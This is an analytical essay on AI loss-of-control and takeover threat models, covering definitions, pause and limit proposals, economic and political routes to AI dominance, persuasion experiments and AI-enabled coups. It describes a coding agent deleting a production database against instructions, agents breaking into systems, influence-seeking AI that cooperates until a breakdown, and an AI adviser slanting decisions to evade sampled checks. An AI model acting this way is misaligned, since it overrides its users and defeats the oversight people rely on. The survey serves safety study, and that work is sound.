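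Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, show how much the choice of definition matters. A coding agent once wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU's definition, because the user clearly couldn't direct the system reliably. It doesn't count under the report's, because people regained control easily. Loss of control is already happening under the EU's definition, but it seems implausible that any AI then on the market could cause it as the report defines it.

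According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the report's 2026 edition changed the wording to require that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This settles whether a very difficult recovery is enough, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the earlier version. The new wording is also closer to the soft point of no return. Regaining control would be extremely costly for a country that could switch off its AI only by shutting its hospitals and banks, even though the switch worked. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also notes that when recovery is impossible, the result may be something other than extinction, such as the complete marginalisation of humanity, but it would last indefinitely.

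Neither kind of definition works well as a trigger for action. If a government waits until the report's definition applies, recovery will already be extremely difficult. The EU's wording would apply earlier, but it would also apply constantly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, points out that even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has technically escaped control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date". Graded warnings would help. One scheme mentioned in the paper has levels from 0 to 5, so a government could start on a slow measure such as a treaty at level 1 and save a forced shutdown for level 5.

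Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, with human extinction as the main case. They searched 130 works for scenarios and found 40 that involved loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on.

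The three degrees are sensible, but we can learn little about irreversibility from the evidence behind them. The researchers plotted each scenario by its severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt, but they used the same estimate of economic damage for both because they had nothing better. Their graph therefore can't show a minor harm that nobody can undo, or a severe one that people reverse in a week. They also excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, and Kokotajlo's second and third examples are mostly of that kind.

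Chin and colleagues object that most definitions of loss of control never explain what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that whether it has been lost depends on whose control is meant. A company may have full control of an AI that leaves a town without work or any say in the matter. On this view, systems far weaker than superintelligence can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. The definition is useful because it shows that an off switch doesn't protect people whose interests its owner ignores. It is probably too broad for emergency planners, though, because governments and employers have always caused people to lose control in this sense.

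### Acting without an alarm

The response-time example assumed a clear alarm in month 20. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that there won't be one. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

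If three students had each decided independently, with a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups. In the experiment, someone did so in three groups out of eight. Eight groups is a small sample, but the result with the actors also suggests that students were less likely to report the smoke when others were present. The students could all see the smoke, and Yudkowsky concludes that they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone learns at the same time that leaving is socially acceptable.

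Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, restates Yudkowsky's claim in terms of common knowledge. In her version, no future development in AI will make the danger so clear that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so stops being embarrassed to panic. If that is right, people who wait for such a development will wait until it is too late.

The incidents of 2026 partly test Yudkowsky's claim that no event will settle the argument, and the claim has held up so far. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called the event a warning shot, paused some of its training twice and cancelled a release. It did much more than most of Latané and Darley's students, so a frightening event can evidently change behaviour before everyone agrees what it means. But the largest changes came from the company that had been embarrassed, and people still disagree about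 what the incident showed.

His argument gives people a reason not to wait for consensus, but it leaves open whether they should act now or in five years. The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the threshold is near. Choosing when to act requires at least a rough estimate of when the threshold might come.

### A pivotal act, a halt or a limit

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the first project with a sufficiently powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this act, but uses it to show how large a pivotal act would have to be.

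A pivotal act would deal with Kokotajlo's first example, in which a cautious company is about to lose to reckless rivals. It would also be quick, because nobody else would have to agree. But an AI capable of it would be far past the level at which a failure is fatal, so the project would have to survive the first critical try before it could act. Yudkowsky accepts this and denies that a weaker AI could perform such an act. Any government that learned that a company was planning to disable the world's computers would also have a strong reason to attack the company first.

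By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for governments to stop the race. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, an essay in *Time* magazine, he asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down all large GPU clusters and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Such a halt wouldn't require anyone to align a superhuman AI, but nearly every country that could build one would have to agree to the halt, or at least be afraid to defy it. That makes it the slowest option in the response-time example, and the one with the strongest case for starting early. Governments could start tracking chips and training inspectors now, so that they would be able to halt AI development if they later decided to.

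Kokotajlo has also begun planning around the problem. In 2026 he discussed a scenario called "Plan A" on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The conversation covers whether slowing down is better than shutting down, how countries might cheat, and an enforcement method called "mutually assured compute destruction". The name comes from nuclear deterrence and suggests that each side could destroy the other's AI computers if the other broke the agreement. If such threats worked, countries might not have to wait years for a full inspection system, but a false accusation could start a war.

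The newest proposal is from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who suggested on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

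This rule avoids two of the difficulties above. It depends on the AI's ability, so nobody has to predict when AI will become dangerous. Development also stops unless someone makes the case for continuing, so there is no need to wait for an alarm. But the rule requires a good measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

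Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could keep training its model to finish tasks, which can make the model far more useful and more dangerous without improving its text prediction. Two models with the same perplexity might then differ enormously in their ability to break into computers or resist a shutdown.

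A mixture of tests might answer Kaplan's objections to the yardstick. The requirement for adequate safeguards is harder to fix. If Yudkowsky is right that some failures appear only past the dangerous level, no company can honestly show that its safeguards will work there, and the agreement should become a permanent ban at that level. In practice, though, a company that had spent billions on its next model would be under great pressure to judge its own safeguards adequate. A voluntary agreement also doesn't restrain companies that don't sign it.

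### The cost of acting too early

Acting too late could be fatal, but acting too early has drawbacks that differ between the proposals. A strict halt would delay new medicines as well as new dangers. If only the careful developers obeyed it, they would lose their lead, and somebody less careful might build the first dangerous AI. Early warnings also reduce trust when the predicted danger doesn't arrive. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will encourage false alarms and leave the public sceptical of the whole subject.

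A later date for superintelligence has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that with more time, people who want to reduce the risk can invest their money, train more researchers and accumulate knowledge. But its author thinks that authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence over the future if AI arrived later, and that an extreme concentration of power would be the greater worry if it arrived sooner.

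Extra time for safety work may also bring diminishing returns. If each doubling of the time available does the same amount of good, stretching the crucial period from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to arrange. This is a good argument for saving political effort for a short pause near the threshold. But it depends on people recognising the crucial period when it arrives, and Yudkowsky doubts that they will.

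How the harm from intervening early compares with the harm from waiting depends mostly on how likely one thinks the danger is. In the earlier case, the threshold is equally likely to fall at any time between months 12 and 36. If a law in force by the threshold would prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe, each month of delay during that period adds about a 1 in 24 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, hardly any benefit of AI could justify waiting.

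If there is only a 1 per cent chance that any AI will reach the threshold in this period, and a 10 per cent chance that the law would work, a month's delay adds a 1 in 24,000 chance that everyone dies. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is an expected loss of roughly 340,000 lives. About five million people die worldwide each month. If the law also delayed AI that could prevent 7 per cent of those deaths, it would cause about as many deaths as it prevented.

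Only someone who accepts the second set of numbers can reasonably oppose the law, and neither set comes from measurement. A sceptic might fairly object that multiplying a guessed probability by the population of the Earth can be made to justify almost any policy, though the objection applies equally to guesses about how many lives AI will save.

Preparation is easier to defend than restriction because it does little harm if the danger turns out to be distant. Laboratories can test their off switches, and governments can draft laws and track advanced chips, without stopping anyone's research. In the response-time example, nine months of such preparation made a law one month early instead of eight months late. Preparation helps less with a treaty, because much of the 30 months a treaty takes would be spent persuading other governments to sign.

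## The economic route to AI dominance

Ordinary business activity could make AI impossible to dislodge. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give two separate reasons to expect AI to take over the most important decisions in an economy. A misaligned AI might gather resources on purpose, because resources help with almost any goal. Or firms and governments might hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than people and their competitors are doing the same. This second route doesn't require anyone, including the AI, to plan a takeover. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, since machines' abilities will keep growing much faster than people's.

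### Gathering resources on purpose

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists business strategy, scientific research, engineering and persuasion among the tasks that bring significant power to anyone who does them extremely well. An AI with these skills might start by selling software online, then use the profit to rent computers and run more copies of itself. The copies would earn more, and the AI could use some of the money to pay people to sign contracts, open bank accounts and do physical work, perhaps without knowing who employed them.

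The speed of this growth depends on how much more a copy earns than it costs. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 a month to run. If it earns $900, the business shrinks. If it earns $1,100 and spends the surplus on more copies, their number grows by 10 per cent a month and takes about six years to go from one to a thousand. If it earns $1,500, reaching a thousand takes 17 months. In practice, each copy would earn less as more of them competed for the same customers. The early stages are easy to reverse, because a bank can freeze the business's account and a cloud company can close its account.

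In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a version in which the AI never has to leave its owners' computers. Developers try many variants of a system and keep the ones that score well. A variant that seeks influence will also score well, because good work is its best way to gain more. Christiano says he doesn't know how often developers would stumble on such systems, but he thinks they would be hard to root out, since a company that gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest is rewarding them for how they seem.

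At first these systems would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. A few might fail openly, and Christiano imagines an automated company that runs off with the money. People would fix such failures as they occurred, but he worries that if they fix the small ones quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

The situation becomes irreversible when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Until then, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating. After that point, it may gain more from a breakdown, which a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off. A few systems misbehave, the disruption pushes others into conditions unlike those of their training, and more of them fail, leaving people with powerful systems they can't get rid of.

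One objection is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they would have a reason to restrain other systems. That seems right as long as their position is secure. But if they expect people to take their influence away, a breakdown might be their best chance of keeping it.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

The other half of Christiano's essay describes how humans could lose control even if no AI seeks influence. For example, a bank's loan officers might at first check every decision that its AI recommends. The checks take a day and rarely improve anything, so a competitor drops its own checks and lends within minutes, and the bank has to follow. Ten years later the bank has no loan officers, and its managers ask an AI whether the lending is sound. The regulator can't review a million loans by hand, so it uses AI too. The bank could have reversed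 any one of these steps at the time, but to reverse them all it would have to rebuild a profession that no longer exists while its customers left for faster competitors.

Christiano expects the results to drift away from what people want, because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and an AI that optimises the number may well discourage reports. For a while people could notice this and choose a better measure. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct, and they would delegate the corrections to AI as well. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

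In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Once they do nearly all the work, people have nobody else to turn to, and nearly everyone who does anything is an AI that doesn't want people to undo the change. If the AIs had no such preference, reversing the change would still be extremely expensive, but nobody would be resisting it. If they are misaligned, people therefore face something closer to deliberate resistance, even if the AIs did nothing to bring about the delegation.

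### What people lose when nobody needs them

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, extends this argument from companies to whole societies. Jedlička (2026) summarises its three strands in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In the economy, AI replaces people first as workers and then as decision-makers. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch. In politics, the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that runs on AI and has little need for democratic participation. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely, since people without economic power find it harder to defend their political rights.

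On this argument, people have influence partly because others need them. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, educated and reasonably content. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable, and that full automation would remove it. Laws and habits might protect people's rights for some time afterwards, but a government that ignored those rights would no longer risk losing labour, soldiers or tax revenue that it needed.

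Oil states are the standard comparison, because their governments get most of their income from oil instead of workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, concludes that countries should pass such taxes before their governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose their political voice than that they would starve. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

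Even generous state payments could leave people insecure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says that if people's only income came from the state, the way to get ahead would be to lobby for a larger share. Many would become more or less full-time activists. They might also have to compete with AI, because the resources that support one person could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic and deserving.

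The argument about culture is similar. In the past, a movement that stopped its members from working or having children usually became weaker relative to others. If AI did all the work, a society could adopt ideas that were very bad for people without becoming any poorer.

### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would keep their legal power to own companies and vote even after losing their wages. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent. Competition doesn't require AIs to own anything either, because a person can compete effectively by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes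 a legal form for AI agents, likewise relies on people's power to elect representatives and regulate AI.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose nearly all their power, but expects that power to go to a small group of people. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would be disempowered if their AIs were aligned. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

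Beren Millidge disagrees in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to profit from factories and railways. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, because the new kinds of capital grew much faster than farmland and people who started with far less overtook the aristocrats. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital too, so those who own most of today's capital may own little of what matters later.

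This history shows that a ruling class can lose its position without losing its property. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, the factory owners, so Davidson could use the same example to argue that power will move to whoever owns the AI. For Millidge's conclusion to follow, AIs would have to keep the gains under their own control, as the industrialists did, which again requires misalignment or laws that let AIs own property.

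A better reply is that an owner's legal control is limited by how well they understand what the company does. A shareholder who can't follow this must rely on advisers, and Christiano expects investors to end up surrounded by AI advisers who manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect. Davidson himself describes how this could happen without any AI seeking power. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Those who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

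Giving everybody a loyal AI adviser might not be enough either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that AI could improve coordination inside companies and states much more than it helps individuals, who would grow relatively weaker even as their own tools improved. It argues that, besides AI advisers, people would need a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful.

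Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society moves towards disaster without seriously fighting back. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, form movements and perhaps panic early, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Jedlička thinks such upheavals could begin before advanced AI arrives.

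This is a good criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as smooth, but resistance may fail. Christiano's essay describes popular pushes for reform and some states that "really put on the brakes". He expects the movements to be badly aimed and the states to fall behind economically and militarily. Whether he is right depends largely on whether the leading countries slow down together.

Davidson's more practical argument for optimism is that people have time to notice and respond to a gradual problem. This is true in the early stages, when a bank still has loan officers, but not after the soft point of no return, when the people who could act depend on the systems they would have to remove. On balance, Davidson's objection makes the disempowerment of everyone look unlikely if AI is well aligned with its owners, but it gives the rest of the population little reason for optimism. *Redistributive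 Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a narrow group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centres, would capture most of the gains unless governments redistributed them.

### Self-sufficiency

An AI could not safely get rid of people while it needed them to run power stations and chip factories, however rich it became. According to an essay on the AI Impacts blog, killing everyone would be suicide for such an AI, because the electricity would fail and AI chips last only about five to seven years. If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly mixed, an AI that couldn't make new ones would lose about a sixth of its computing power each year. It might slow the loss by running the chips gently and salvaging others, but it would eventually need a way to replace them.

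*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes the end of this dependence as a milestone. Self-sufficient AI could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people, and Cotra thinks it plausible within five to ten years. It would need robots to run mines, factories and power plants, and to repair one another.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within ten years at more than half. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

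Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots have adequate bodies and poor brains, so better AI would make them useful quickly. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a prototype that runs for two hours and needs repair after a few days is very different from a person who can work for 30 years. He once reported on a company whose simple delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later they still weren't everywhere, though the company had grown much bigger.

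Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her first point is stronger for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of obscure companies that supply them.

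An AI could dominate people well before it becomes fully self-sufficient. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as it tells them. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI that needs a million workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it doesn't have to obey them. It could get them to work by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

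Cotra therefore asks how many people AI needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, a workforce so large that it would be very hard to coerce or replace in secret. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or frightened helpers would be enough. She thinks it might fall that far while robots still need some human help. Lee thinks the minimum will stay much higher, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If AI needs copper from a mine in Chile and the robots there can do only 99 per cent of the work, somebody has to be there to do the rest.

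### Robots that build robots

Self-sufficiency could come quickly if robots began to build robots. Factory owners today have little reason to double their machinery, because they would have nobody to operate the extra machines. In the proposed industrial explosion, they could manufacture the workers too, so they could reinvest far more of what they produced, and growth would compound.

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, an aluminium smelter needs ore and electricity, a power plant needs turbines, and a turbine factory needs metal and machine tools. From these requirements he calculates that, with American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions, the economy could at most double its physical output about once a year. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots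 and chips would barely change this, because they make up a small part of the total.

Growiec and Prettner expect output in a fully automated economy to grow at a rate approaching that of computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double about every 2.6 to 3.8 years.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, fastest growth | About 1 year | The economy reinvests as much as it can |
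| Binder, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | New factories take time to build |
| Binder, half for people | 20 months | Half of output goes to reinvestment |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years | Solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2.6 to 3.8 years | Growth keeps pace with computing hardware |

The figures measure different things, since Binder counts physical goods and avoids converting them into GDP. But they all describe growth far faster than any in economic history, beginning after AI can do essentially every job. Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Prices of physical goods would initially rise as investors competed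 for machinery, and factories might hire more people for a while.

The weakest assumption is that good enough AI will lead to good enough robots. Binder argues that hands matter less than people think, because amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks, and engineers can redesign tools for machines. Lee partly concedes this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted existing machines with bigger knobs. Poor reliability is harder to work around. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but would earn back only about $5,000 if it wore out after one week.

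Lee's last 1 per cent of tasks would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. If people had to do one task in a hundred, the limit would be a hundredfold. The economy could therefore become enormous while AI still depended on people. As long as AI needed them, those people could stop all production by refusing to work, so each of them would have far more bargaining power than a worker has today.

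An industrial explosion under human control would not be an AI takeover, and it could build houses and hospitals for everyone. But it would complete both economic paths, because a misaligned AI would gain the machines it needs to survive without people, and governments would no longer need workers or most taxpayers. Binder thinks it would be very hard to prevent, because a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

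### How far dependence has gone

In 2026 AI was still bad at running a business. In August, Binder compared watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. That is a casual remark and not a measurement, but it suggests that AI was still some way from deliberately building up wealth through honest trade. An AI that can't reliably make a profit from one shop can't pay for a thousand copies of itself. Theft may be the nearer danger, since agents had already broken into real companies' systems during tests, but those agents did not establish a lasting source of income or gain computers that their developers couldn't shut off.

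Delegation had gone further, especially in programming. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI was typically far cheaper than people at transcription, routine translation and small programs. Yet his attempts to automate his own research job had failed, and OpenAI's staff still had to step in during many of the longer tasks they delegated. A software company that lost its AI tomorrow would suffer badly, but most of its engineers learned to program without AI and could do so again. A company whose engineers had never programmed without AI would find the loss much harder to recover from, and such companies could exist within a decade or two.

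Robots were furthest behind. According to Cotra, factories were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which were not yet very useful. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold a child-sized model for about $13,500. General-purpose systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would reach about ten million a year after ten years. Lee expects specialised machines to do most of the work in the meantime, with a person nearby to load and repair them, so a factory could become highly automated and still be far from running without people.

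In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs by 2034. He expects adoption to take longer, as it did with personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread through offices after they became useful for most jobs. But AI can help with its own adoption, so he gives even odds that it will be doing half of knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do nearly all of it.

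He gives the same odds that, within those ten years, people will lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This could happen, for example, if AI controlled so much of the economy and government that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He also sees a 25 per cent chance that it will take less than three years, an estimate he calls "hand-wavey". His median dates make irreversible dependence more likely in the 2040s than in the 2020s, but his range includes the early 2030s.

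Better measurements would narrow that range. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, from mines to data centres, and count the people each stage still needs. If that count began to fall quickly, governments could notice years before it reached zero.

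## The political route to AI dominance

An AI could be impossible to remove even if it still needed people to run its power stations, as long as nobody with the authority to remove it was willing to. It could reach that position by persuading the public, becoming an adviser officials can't do without, helping a small group of people seize the state, or winning defenders who oppose switching it off. These routes require very different abilities, and researchers have studied persuasion far more thoroughly than the rest.

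### Persuading the public

To gain power through persuasion, an AI would have to change people's minds, reach enough of them, and keep them persuaded until they voted. Current systems can change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the model argued for it. Compared with a control group, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

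The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Storytelling and moral appeals worked less well, and information about the individual user added less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate, but claims tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive settings, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

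Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model with a thousand times the compute would gain less than five points. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold for a superintelligence.

AI is also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over 18,978 conversations. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with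 the debaters, who had by then practised against it.

Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. If the shift in opinion had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, as the 2025 result might suggest, only about 1 per cent of it would have been left after five months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts.

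AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, with 14,779 participants across the two. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

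### Why a shift in a survey is not control of a government

In all of these experiments, people were paid to discuss a subject they had not chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose the subject. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

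The hidden persuasion had a small but detectable effect on a three-question index of opinion, about a tenth as large as the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings, and four in ten participants never encountered the argument. Participants who encountered it more often didn't change their minds more. Users also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A determined company could train a model specially for the task or make it argue more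 forcefully, neither of which Velez and colleagues tried. But they had picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

Even a small effect could decide a close race. If half of all voters used a chatbot that moved 1 per cent of its users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point.

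A government elected this way would still face courts, a legislature and officials who can refuse unlawful orders. Rival parties could use AI to win voters back, and another election would follow in a few years. To make the result permanent, the winners would have to remove those checks, perhaps by cancelling elections or by giving one AI control over what everybody reads.

Until then, regulators, competitors and voters could all stop the AI. Outside auditors could help by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in its answers. Ordinary users are poor at noticing falsehoods. In the contests with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly listeners felt the persuader had lied.

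An AI could also block action without winning any argument. Kokotajlo gives the example of persuasion tools that make politics hopelessly tribal, where continued disagreement would be enough to delay action until it is too late.

### Advising officials

The chatbot in the American experiment rarely got to discuss policy. An AI that advises a government would discuss policy often, because officials would keep asking about it. It would also need to convince far fewer people.

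Such an AI would have to give better advice than the civil service on most subjects, for long enough that officials stopped paying for a second opinion. It could then influence decisions without lying, by choosing which options to present and which risks to mention. If a ministry made 2,000 decisions a year on AI advice and the AI slanted 20 of them to its own advantage, officials who thoroughly checked a random 5 per cent would have roughly a 36 per cent chance of checking none of the 20. If they did find one, it might well look like an ordinary mistake.

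Knowing more about an issue gives some protection against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. The participants were members of the public. Experienced officials might resist better, or they might be too busy to check the AI's claims.

Ministers can dismiss an AI adviser as long as they have somebody else to ask. A parliament could keep its own analysts, and a ministry could put important questions to AIs from rival developers, although systems trained on similar material may share a bias. Once the human analysts have retired, a minister could still legally switch the AI off, but she would have only the AI to advise her on whether to do so. The dependence would then be very hard to reverse, as with the bank that had lost its loan officers.

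The adviser's makers might instead control its influence, with the AI doing exactly what they want. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive AI, the companies that control it could decide which positions it argues for.

### Helping a small group seize the state

An AI that obeys its user perfectly could still help end a democracy. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

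Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of these people can refuse or warn somebody. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, but they show how much the size of its army and civil service protects a country.

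AI could make most of those people unnecessary. A head of state could insist that the AI used in government and the armed forces obey his orders even when they break the law. He could then use it to monitor and censor his opponents without any official's help, and with autonomous weapons he might not need soldiers either.

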